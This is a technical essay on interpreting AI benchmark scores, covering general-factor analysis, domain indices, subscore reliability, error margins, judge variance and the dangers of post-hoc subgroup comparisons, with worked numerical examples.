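All three designs contribute to the hypervolume, which is the area of the chart that they dominate, up to a fixed reference point. With the reference point at 1.1 on both scales, A and C cover 0.36, and adding B raises the area to 0.48. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of this measure to score sets of circuits on 45 problems.

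The hypervolume also depends on the scales and the reference point. *Large Language Models as Amortized Pareto-Front Generators for Constrained Bi-Objective Convex Optimization* (2026) fixes both in advance so that a model's answers can't change them. But the hypervolume is still a single number, and it doesn't show whether a model found fast designs, efficient ones or both.

Some requirements shouldn't be open to trade-offs. Ali and colleagues propose scoring only the platforms that first pass tests of requirements such as authorisation and resistance to malicious instructions. The bank's comparison included no such tests, so even its top-rated platform might have failed one.

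## Whether domain scores say more than the overall score

Most benchmark scores are correlated, so a model that outscores other models in maths usually outscores them in coding, law and biology too. If a single ability were behind all these results, a domain score would only be a noisier measurement of what the overall score already measures, and most apparent strengths and weaknesses would be due to chance. Researchers call such a shared dimension a general factor and look for it in how scores vary together across many systems. A measure of how even one system's scores are, such as HARMONY, therefore can't detect it.

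### How much one dimension explains

The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA). It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. This sum is the first component. Each later component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation while having no correlation with the earlier ones. If k benchmarks have the same spread, and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

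(1 + (k − 1) r) / k

For five unrelated benchmarks this is 20%, and for five with a correlation of 0.9 it is 92%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* ran this analysis on the data for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. The first component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it works much like an average.

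Epoch AI then compared the other components with those of random data of the same shape. Only one was even borderline significant. It gave positive weights to agent tasks such as operating a computer, and negative weights to visual tasks and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled these gaps using the scores of similar models, which may have made the table look more regular than it is.

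Other studies found a larger share for one dimension. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, with up to three components exceeding chance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and ten benchmarks, found 75%. The share depends on which models and benchmarks the researchers include.

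Even when one component accounts for most of the variance in benchmark scores, the remaining differences can matter. Suppose models' scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the component accounts for 90% of the variance, the remaining differences have a standard deviation of about 6 points. If it accounts for half, that figure rises to about 14 points. Some of this is noise, but a buyer would care about the rest.

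### One ability or many improvements at once

A general factor in benchmark scores can arise without a general ability in the models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that newer models do better at nearly everything, which alone makes benchmarks correlate. Among 19 models with scores on five well-known benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, and for 77% after Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time. Scores may also correlate because models learn from overlapping collections of text and developers work to improve their results on the same benchmarks.

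Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in one large leaderboard looked like a proxy for size. When Kearns built size into the statistical model, this factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a PCA-based approach did.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. Its share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among models released after September 2024. But the later group has only four models, far too few to estimate the share. Across all 22 models with scores on these benchmarks, the first component accounted for 93%.

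Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all those tasks. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, but developers work on all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

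The Claude component is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a side effect. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence and suggests that a better test would be to see whether models' general ability also predicts their scores on a very unusual task. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

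Domain profiles would be more informative in a contingent world, since a company that neglected a domain would fall behind in it. But such a gap would reflect the company's training priorities and be weak evidence about architecture.

### An index for one domain

The ECI treats each benchmark score as the result of a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the formula is

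predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI calculates a maths index by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimating each model's capability from its maths scores alone. A model with a general score of 155 and a maths score of 160 does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. The 5-point difference somewhat understates the gap between the model's performance in maths and in other domains, because the maths benchmarks also count towards the general score.

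The formula also accounts for scores bunching together near 100%. Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 155 and 125. If a model's capability rose from 155 to 160, its predicted score would rise from 50% to 62% on the harder benchmark but only from 95% to 97% on the easier one, and the index would treat both gains as the same improvement.

This makes the index better than raw scores for comparing domains of different difficulty, but it can't be used to tell whether AI is improving faster in maths than in coding, because Epoch AI scales every domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. A model also needs only two benchmarks in a domain to get a score. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty partly by resampling a model's benchmarks at random with repeats allowed, and when there are only two, half of the samples contain the same benchmark twice.

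Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models scored higher on the software index than on the general one in most generations. Because this pattern recurred in new models, it is better evidence of a lasting strength than one model's profile. The weakness in maths seems less permanent, because Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their general scores in maths. A gap that a company can close from one version to the next is unlikely to be a fixed property of its architecture.

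### Testing the domains of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions in eight categories, such as mathematics, chemistry and engineering. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) tests whether these categories measure different abilities. It starts with the 513 multiple-choice questions without images and drops 85 that no model answered correctly. The analysis covers the remaining 428 questions and 29 models with nearly complete answers.

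Sharma and colleagues fitted an item response model, which works like the ECI formula but applies to single questions:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j (θ_i − b_j)))

θ_i is the ability of model i, b_j is the difficulty of question j, and a_j measures how well the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. There is only one ability per model, so any pattern that follows the domains would have to show up in what the formula fails to explain.

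Their most sensitive test applied PCA to the questions instead of the models. If chemistry were a separate ability, models that got one chemistry question right should tend to get others right, and those questions should cluster together. The domain labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the three main components.

That number means little without a comparison, because even sorting the 428 questions into eight groups at random would explain about 1.6% on average. Sharma and colleagues therefore simulated 500 sets of answers from 29 imaginary models that each had a single ability, using the difficulties estimated from the real questions. The labels explained 3.1% on average in these simulations, and more than 4.2% in only 5% of them. The real figure of 3.5% is well within this range.

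To check whether the test could have detected separate abilities, Sharma and colleagues simulated models with two or three abilities, each covering a block of domains, and varied the correlation between the abilities. The test detected the difference in at least 97% of simulations when the correlation was 0.7, 79% when it was 0.8, and only about a third when it was 0.9. The negative result therefore doesn't rule out abilities that are separate but closely related.

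Another of their tests did find differences between domains. When they ranked the models by accuracy in each domain, the median correlation between two domains' rankings was 0.43. In simulations that gave each model a single ability, this median averaged 0.68, and it was 0.43 or lower in only 0.6% of them. Running four tests makes a chance result more likely, but multiplying 0.6% by four to correct for that still gives only 2.4%.

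These two results are hard to reconcile. Simulated abilities with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 typically produce a ranking correlation of about 0.43, but the label test would almost certainly have detected them. Each domain may have small peculiarities of its own, which the simulations with two or three blocks of domains didn't include. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the domain scores don't justify claims about distinct abilities. That seems right for this part of the exam, about a fifth of the whole, but the results don't establish that one ability explains everything.

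The domain scores are even less useful for comparing the best models, because few questions in this set were of the right difficulty for the two or three strongest.

### Separate abilities for 56 subjects

With data from thousands of models, researchers can estimate ability in each domain directly. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, using 4,272 models and 13,232 questions from 56 MMLU subjects. Across pairs of subjects, the median correlation between raw scores was 0.916.

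Xie and colleagues gave each model a separate ability in every subject, as well as a general ability. They chose the values that minimise

lack of fit to the answers + λ Σ sin(θ_t, θ_G)

Here θ_t lists all the models' abilities in subject t, and θ_G lists their general abilities. The sine is 0 when the two lists agree perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. If λ is zero, the models' abilities in each subject depend only on that subject's questions, and if λ is very large, their abilities are the same in every subject. Xie and colleagues chose a value in between by testing how well each candidate value predicted held-back answers.

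The table converts some of the sines into correlations with general ability. It also shows how closely each subject's ranking of the models matches the general ranking.

| Subject | Correlation with general ability | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| High school physics | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Global facts | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| College mathematics | 0.66 | 0.44 |

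The correlation is above 0.99 for more than half of the subjects. The penalty raises these correlations, so they don't prove that psychology questions measure only general ability. The subjects with lower correlations are more informative, because their correlations stayed lower despite the penalty. Many of these subjects involve maths or physics.

These exceptions also affect the overall ranking. When Xie and colleagues forced all the subjects to share one ability, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places. The models that fell furthest had done especially well on certain questions in moral scenarios, professional law and elementary maths.

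This is good evidence that one number doesn't fully describe these models, but it doesn't show why. One series of models holds 17 of the top 20 places, and users of the leaderboard had already questioned its unusually strong results. If some models trained on the test questions, they could score higher in particular subjects without being better at them.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six statistical structures on more than 4,000 models from the same organisation's leaderboard. It measured how often each structure gave a correct answer a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. A single general factor did so 90% of the time, and a general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark did so 95% of the time. Separate factors without a general one also reached 95%, but they couldn't account for the correlations between benchmarks. The best description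 therefore seems to need both kinds of factor. A benchmark's own factor could still reflect its question format as much as its subject.

### Shrinkage and Haberman's rule

Designers of school and professional exams have long faced the same problem, since candidates want to know their strengths as well as their total. Their methods start from reliability, the share of the variance in a score that comes from true differences:

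r = true variance / (true variance + chance variance)

Kelley's formula uses it to pull an observed score s towards the average m:

estimate = m + r (s − m)

The estimate equals the observed score when reliability is 1 and the average when reliability is 0, because the score then contains no information about the individual system. Adjusting scores toward the average in this way is called shrinkage, and it corrects for the luck that usually contributes to very high and very low scores.

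The overall score can also predict ability in a domain. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed comparing the two predictions by their average squared error. As Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, explain, the comparison starts from a crude guess that everyone is average. Using the domain score reduces the squared error of that guess by a share equal to r. Using the overall score reduces it by the squared correlation between the overall score and true ability in the domain. The domain score is worth reporting only if

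r > (correlation of overall score with true domain ability)²

Suppose a benchmark has one domain with 100 questions and another with 20. Across systems, true success rates average 50% in each domain, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the rates in the two domains have a correlation of 0.8. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the two domain scores.

| | Long domain | Short domain |
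|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 20 |
| True variance | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Chance variance | 0.0024 | 0.0120 |
| Error removed by the domain score (r) | 81% | 45% |
| Error removed by the overall score | 64% | 64% |

The chance variance is the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 here, divided by the number of questions. The overall score has a variance of 0.0126, and its covariance with true ability in either domain is (0.010 + 0.008) / 2 = 0.009. Its squared correlation with that ability is therefore 0.009² / (0.010 × 0.0126), or 0.64.

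The long domain passes Haberman's rule and the short one fails. If a system scores 70% in both, Kelley's formula gives estimates of 66% for the long domain and 59% for the short one.

The best estimate combines both domain scores. For the short domain it is

50% + 0.46 × (long score − 50%) + 0.29 × (short score − 50%)

The estimate for the short domain gives more weight to the long domain's score than to the short domain's own. A system that scored 60% in the long domain and 40% in the short one would get an estimate of 52% for the short one, slightly above average, even though the raw scores alone would make that domain look like a weakness.

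A domain can fail this rule even if it has many questions. Sinharay and colleagues work through a school reading test with 55 questions on the meaning of words and 18 on comprehension. The domain scores would remove 85% and 59% of the error, but the total would remove 87% and 78%, so neither domain score is worth reporting. The two skills have a true correlation of about 0.92, and the word questions make up most of the total.

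Such failures are common. In a survey of 25 exams that Sinharay and colleagues describe, 16 had no domain score that passed. Simulations suggested that a domain needs roughly 20 questions and a true correlation with the other domains below about 0.85. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a quick approximation:

value added = 1.15 + 0.51 r − 0.67 c

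where c is the true correlation between the domain and the rest of the test. A result above 1 favours reporting the domain score. The example above gives 1.03 for the long domain and 0.85 for the short one, so the approximation leads to the same decisions.

Score profiles based on only a few questions per domain often differ from one test form to the next. Sinharay and colleagues divided the maths and science questions from an exam for teachers into three similar forms, each with ten questions per subject. Of the 373 people who scored 5 in maths and 7 in science on one form, only about half did better in science than in maths on each of the other two. This was partly because the maths questions were easier on average, but extra maths lessons based on the first result would still have wasted many people's time.

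Applying these thresholds to AI requires care, because reliability depends on how much the systems differ. If the standard deviation in the example fell from 10 points to 5, the long domain's reliability would drop from 0.81 to 0.50. The same 100 questions can therefore be reliable for comparing small models with large ones but much less reliable for comparing the leading few. Readers often cannot check a published benchmark's reliability for the comparison they want to make. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 61% defined what they measured as a combination of several abilities, but only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

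### Why similar models can hide large interactions

PCA describes only the differences present in a sample. If every system in the sample is a single agent, PCA can't show the effect of using a team, however large it is. A strong general factor in such a sample is therefore consistent with the experiments in which changing from one agent to a team raised finance scores by 28 points and lowered planning scores by 29.

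The number of teams in the sample also matters. Suppose single agents' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points in both finance and planning, the correlation between the two domains is 0.9, and switching to a team always has the effects above.

| Share of teams in the sample | Correlation of finance and planning | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.86 | 93% |
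| 50% | 0.26 | 63% |

Using a team has the same effect in every row. An analyst who had only the sample with 1% teams would probably conclude that one factor explains nearly everything. That would be right for most of the systems in the sample, but badly wrong for someone deciding whether to use a team.

Public leaderboards are closer to the top of this table. About 98% of the models that Xie and colleagues analysed are community-made variants of a fairly small set of base models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues warn that such entries aren't independent, because many are retrained, merged or compressed versions of the same few models. In their data, a model's contributor explained about 9% of the variance relevant to rankings, more than its architecture did. The leaderboard includes little architectural variety, so this result doesn't show that architecture has little effect in general.

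A controlled comparison also removes the main source of the general factor. Models on a leaderboard differ in size, age and training, which affect almost every benchmark. When researchers run the same model in two architectures, those differences cancel out, and most of the remaining variation comes from the architecture and chance. An interaction that accounts for 2% of the variance on a leaderboard could account for most of the variance in such an experiment, even if it were no larger in points.

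For the same reason, shrinkage can hide a real architectural affinity. The formulas assume that a system resembles the population that supplied the averages and correlations. Suppose a developer adds the first model with a fixed-size memory to a leaderboard of transformers. The model does well on knowledge questions and badly on a short test of looking things up in long texts. Those two scores may rise together among transformers, so the combined estimate would raise the lookup score and make a real weakness look like chance error. The developer could get a better estimate by giving the new model more lookup questions, or by estimating the correlations from several models with the same kind of memory.

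## How large a domain gap must be before it means anything

The number of questions needed in a domain depends on the claim. Estimating one system's score takes the fewest. Showing that one system beats another takes more, and showing that an architecture suits one domain better than another takes even more, because it requires comparing the gap between systems in one domain with the gap in the other.

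### From one score to a difference between gaps

Suppose a system would solve a share p of all possible items in a domain, and the benchmark has n independent items marked right or wrong. The standard error of the domain score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

SE(score) = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If two systems each answer their own n items, the variances of their scores add up. With both systems near 50%, this gives

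SE(gap) = √(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

A claim of affinity says that the gap is larger in one domain than in another, so it involves four scores:

SE(difference between gaps) = √(4 × 0.25/n) = √(1/n)

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin. The table shows these margins in percentage points.

| Items per domain | One score | Gap between two systems | Difference between two gaps |
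|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 | ±28 | ±39 |
| 100 | ±10 | ±14 | ±20 |
| 400 | ±5 | ±7 | ±10 |
| 784 | ±3.5 | ±5 | ±7 |

The margins are widest near 50%. If all the systems score about 90%, they shrink by 40%.

In Kim and colleagues' results, the centralised team's lead over the single agent was 57 points larger in finance than in planning. With 50 financial and 100 planning tasks, the margin of error for just one of their nine models would be about 24 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

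Smaller differences are much harder to detect. With 100 items per domain, a true difference of 10 points between two gaps would produce a statistically significant result only 17% of the time. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%, meaning that four out of five such experiments would detect the difference. This requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1 / 0.10² ≈ 784

items in each domain. The 1.96 sets the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 puts the true difference far enough above the threshold for 80% of estimates to clear it. Detecting a 10-point gap within a single domain takes half as many items, 392.

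### The same items, answered more than once

Most benchmarks give every system the same items, which makes the gap more precise. An unusually hard set of items lowers both scores, and much of this error cancels when we subtract one from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended this paired analysis at a time when few developers published error bars at all. The formula is

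SE(paired gap) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two systems' scores on individual items. When items are marked right or wrong, the precision depends on how often the systems' results differ. Suppose system A beats system B by 10 points on 100 items. If only A is right on 20 items and only B is right on 10, the margin is 11 points. If those numbers are 30 and 20, the margin is 14 points, the same as with separate items. The average scores don't reveal which case applies, so readers need item-level results.

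A model may also solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. If each system attempts each item K times, the variance of its score is

(variance between items + run-to-run variance / K) / n

Miller gives an example in which a model's chances of solving the items are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The variance between items is then 1/12 and the run-to-run variance is 1/6. Running each item twice reduces the total variance by a third, and more runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds in all.

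The next table shows this example for a 10-point difference between gaps, again with 80% power. The calculation uses an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' chances of solving each item.

| Design | Items per domain | Runs per system in each domain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate items, one run each | 784 | 784 |
| Same items, one run each | 653 | 653 |
| Same items, four runs each | 261 | 1,044 |
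| Same items, ten runs each | 183 | 1,830 |

Pairing alone reduces the number of items needed here by only a sixth, because random variation in single runs hides most of the correlation. Repeating the runs reduces the number of items much further but increases the total number of runs. This makes sense when good items are expensive to write and the systems are cheap to run.

In another example, Miller removes run-to-run variance and calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. The correct number is about 727, because pairing halves the variance at the stated correlation of 0.5, but Miller's calculation reduces it by only a third.

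If a model answers the same 100 items three times, the analyst should average the three runs of each item before calculating the margins of error. Treating the results as 300 independent items makes the margins too small. Miller also warns against lowering a model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its answers are, just to reduce the noise. Removing the randomness eliminates the variation between runs but increases the variation between items, because a 60% chance of getting a true-or-false question right becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes zero.

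### Items that share a source

Benchmark items are often not fully independent, because a benchmark may ask several questions about one passage or generate many versions of one problem. On the reading test DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with GSM-Symbolic, which contains many versions of each school maths problem, all made from one template. A small maths model answered the problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem in a set came from a different template, and 9.2 points when a set contained ten versions from each of ten templates.

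The textbook formula says that sharing sources multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (V − 1) ρ)

where V is the number of items per source and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. In GSM-Symbolic ρ was 0.74, so with ten versions per template the standard error grows 2.8 times. The 100 problems are then worth about 13 independent ones. (The measured increase was larger, about 3.5 times, because the 100 separate templates came from a limited pool, so different draws had many templates in common.)

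Similarity between items built from the same template could make a benchmark's domain scores much less reliable. Kamiwaza's enterprise benchmark has 30 versions of each template and only two templates for file operations. If its versions resembled one another as much as those in GSM-Symbolic, the 60 file-operation items would provide less information than three independent ones.

A shared source matters less when the items differ more. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software repositories, and for a typical system ρ was only about 0.04. Even so, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random.

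Ordinary error bars don't account for any of this. With ten templates, the usual 95% intervals contained the right score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, but the method fails when there are very few sources, and with a single repository its intervals never contained the right score. Qiu did better by estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the intervals to match. For ordinary accuracy, these intervals contained the right score between 93% and 98% of the time. The method worked less well for the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts.

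These results are for single scores. How far a gap can be trusted depends on whether items from the same source tend to favour the same system. A template that suits only one system could make it look strong across a whole domain, but a template that is equally hard for both would not.

### Very small domains

The margins so far assume that chance errors follow a bell curve, an assumption that rests on the central limit theorem (CLT). In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that this assumption is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred items. Many domains have far fewer. LiveBench averaged 55 questions per task when they wrote, and some of FrontierMath's 23 categories had fewer than three problems.

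If a system solves all 20 items in a domain, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. If it solves 19, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. The Wilson interval for proportions runs from 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers and from 76% to 99% for 19.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method, which starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the benchmark results. For a difference between gaps, an analyst can draw a success rate for each of the four scores from the updated probabilities, calculate the difference between the two gaps, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval. This version ignores pairing, so the interval will usually be somewhat too wide when the systems answered the same items.

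In simulations with 100 items, 95% intervals based on the bell curve contained the true score 92.5% of the time, a modest shortfall. At that size, items that share a source can distort the intervals far more than the choice of formula does.

### Errors that more items can't remove

When a language model judges the answers, part of the error doesn't shrink as the benchmark grows. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed about 350,000 ratings that nine judge models gave to dozens of systems, on a scale from 0 to 5. For comparisons between systems, the error variance of a system's average rating is

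σ²_si / n_i + σ²_sj / n_j + (σ²_sij + σ²_e / n_r) / (n_i n_j)

where n_i is the number of items, n_j the number of judges and n_r the number of times each judge rates an answer. The first term comes from systems doing better on some items than on others. The second, σ²_sj / n_j, comes from judges that rate particular systems higher or lower than other judges do. It contains no n_i, so adding items can't reduce it. The rest is variation specific to one system, item and judge, plus the variation when a judge repeats a rating.

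When one judge rated two systems on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, their scores had to differ by at least 0.63 points for the gap to be significant with 30 questions, and by at least 0.54 points with the full 80. The variances Anand reports imply that the threshold would still be about 0.47 points with unlimited questions. Anand calls this threshold the minimum detectable difference, but a true difference of exactly that size would be significant only half the time.

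Published improvements are often smaller. Anand found 17 on MT-Bench, all below 0.54 points after conversion to the same scale, with a median of 0.17. One judge drawn from this group couldn't establish these improvements, though they may still be real. The group included an older model and a deliberately weak one, which made the judges disagree more. To reach a conventional standard of reliability with 30 items, MT-Bench needed 25 judges from the full group but only five from the six current models.

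Changing the question judges are asked can help more than adding judges. When Anand asked judges which of two answers was better, they disagreed so little about the systems that one judge was enough. The main analysis covered only 11 systems, but the improvement was far larger than the uncertainty. Comparing answers in pairs also introduced a new bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Showing each pair in both orders balances this out.

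Some judge error cancels in an affinity claim. If a judge overrates one system's writing style equally in law and physics, both gaps grow by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. But a judge that favours long derivations in physics and short answers in law could create an apparent affinity, and adding more questions of the same kinds would make the false result look more certain.

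Other parts of the scoring process can also affect scores more than architecture does. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) compared three designs of sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into simpler features. To score an autoencoder, one language model describes what activates each feature, and another tests how well the description predicts the feature's activity. The researchers also varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions.

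These four choices together explained more of the variance than the design did, on all four measures and for both language models studied. On one measure, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, in a case where the choice of texts accounted for 50%.

The random draw affects comparisons between designs less than these shares suggest. The shares describe the scores of individual features, while a comparison of designs averages over a couple of hundred features, which cancels much of that noise. The choice of texts is more worrying because it also changed the average. In the smaller model, the mean score on the same measure ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the texts. Two research groups using different texts could therefore report a large gap between equally good designs.

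Van der Ben and colleagues tested one layer of each model and used one model for all scoring, so the exact shares may not apply elsewhere. When they kept the scoring process fixed, the largest difference between two designs in the smaller model was 0.44 standard deviations on one measure, but the same two designs differed by only 0.01 on another. A developer who reported only the first measure would have found an architectural effect that the second does not show.

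### Testing many domains at once

At the usual 5% threshold, a test of two equally good systems gives a false alarm one time in twenty. With eight independent domains, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%

Comparing five platforms makes false positives much more common. There are ten pairs of platforms, so eight domains give 80 tests. Even if all five platforms were equally good in every domain, about four of the tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

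The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 80 tests and 100 separate items per domain, a gap would have to exceed 24 points instead of 14. Holm's method applies the same threshold to the strongest result, then relaxes it slightly for each result after that, so it never detects less than Bonferroni's. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false alarms but is designed to keep them to 5% of the significant results on average. It suits a first screening, when the researchers plan to retest whatever they find.

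Affinity claims involve even more possible comparisons. Ten pairs of platforms and 28 pairs of domains give 280 differences between gaps, although many overlap. A better first step is a single test of whether platform and domain interact at all, like the mixed-effects regression Starace used for models and scaffolds.

A multilevel model goes further by estimating all the interactions together. It assumes that they vary around zero with a standard deviation τ, which it estimates from the whole table of scores. It then shrinks each observed interaction towards zero, much as Kelley's formula shrinks domain scores towards the average. The simplest version multiplies it by

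τ² / (τ² + SE²)

The weak point is τ itself, which is hard to estimate from a table of five platforms and eight domains.

### Star signs and other selected gaps

Medical researchers have the same problem when they look for groups of patients who respond differently to a drug. The best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a 1980s trial in which about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks received aspirin or a placebo. Aspirin clearly reduced deaths over the next five weeks. The researchers then divided the patients by star sign to show how misleading subgroups can be.

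| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo | Change in odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 | +9% |
| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 | −28% |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 | −23% |

The death counts come from EBCTCG, an international group that pools the results of breast cancer trials. (Its table prints 564 for the other ten signs, but the totals imply 654.)

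An ordinary test of whether aspirin's effect differs between the two groups wouldn't expose the mistake. Comparing the changes in odds gives a p-value of about 0.002, which looks convincing. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs from twelve, and these two stood out only after the results were in. Multiplying the p-value by 66 gives about 0.13. A correction has to count every comparison the researchers could have picked, including those they never wrote down.

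People are more likely to believe a chance gap between AI domains than a chance result suggesting that Libras should avoid aspirin, because they can usually find a plausible reason for the gap.

A related mistake is to compare significance instead of effects. EBCTCG gives an invented trial in which the treatment seems to almost halve deaths among patients born on odd dates (22 deaths against 38) but not among those born on even dates (18 against 22). Only the first result is significant, yet chance alone would produce a contrast this large about one time in eight. Likewise, a significant lead in finance and a non-significant lead in law don't show that a system is better suited to finance.

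Selection also exaggerates the size of an effect. In ISIS-1, an earlier trial of the drug atenolol, deaths on the first two days fell by 30% overall but by 71% among Leos, the only sign with a significant result. When the researchers counted deaths over the first eight days instead, the only significant benefit was among Scorpios.

The same thing happens with domain gaps. Suppose two systems are equally good in eight domains of 100 separate items each. The largest of the eight gaps would be more than 12 points in half of such benchmarks. Estimates of real differences can be inflated too. If the true difference between two gaps is 10 points, an estimate from 100 items per domain is significant only when it is almost 20 points or more, so the significant estimates average about 25 points. A researcher who published only those would report, on average, about two and a half times the true difference.

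The cleanest remedy is to find a gap with one set of items and measure it with a new set. This is easier for AI researchers than for doctors, because a new trial takes years, while a few hundred more benchmark items might take days to run. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, argues that trials generally can't show directly which categories of patient benefit most, even though doctors would like to know.

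Choosing the domains and predicting the winners in advance also helps, as it does with diagnostic tasks. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* similarly advises medical researchers to check whether a study planned its subgroups before anyone examined the data.

The worst case is a domain defined by the results. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* separates "proper" subgroups, which depend on patients' characteristics at the start, from "improper" ones, which depend on something that happened after treatment began. A domain of "items that the single agent failed" is improper. Suppose the single agent and a team each have a 50% chance of solving any item. On the items that the single agent failed, it scores 0% by definition and the team scores about 50%. The team appears to solve half of the items that the single agent can't, but the single agent would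 also solve about half of them if it tried again.

### A worked verdict on an astronomy gap

In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with extra training in astronomy answer astronomy questions better than general models. They used 204 text-only questions from a US astronomy olympiad. GPT-5 graded each answer as correct (1 point), partly correct (0.5) or incorrect (0), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the answers of some models. The table shows four models' scores as percentages.

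| Model | GPT-5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.8 | 69.4 |
| AstroSage 70B (astronomy model) | 33.3 | 36.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32.8 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.0 | Not tested |

AstroSage leads Llama, a general model of the same size, by 7.35 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% margin on this gap is at most 8.8 points, which gives an interval of −1.5 to 16.2. Both models answered the same questions, which should narrow the interval. If their scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.1 to 13.6. The gap is significant if the correlation is above about 0.3, which seems likely but can't be checked from the averages.

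But some of the questions are parts of longer problems, which widens the margin of error. If each problem had three parts, and the differences between the two models on those parts had a correlation of 0.2, the margin would grow to 7.4 points and the interval would just include zero.

This was also one of three comparisons between an astronomy model and a general one. With a correlation of 0.5 and no shared problems, the p-value is about 0.02, slightly above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.017 for three tests. The gap also depends on which general model is used for comparison. The smaller AstroSage 8B scored 8.3 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B, which scored only 1.7%, but 2 points lower than Llama 3 8B Instruct.

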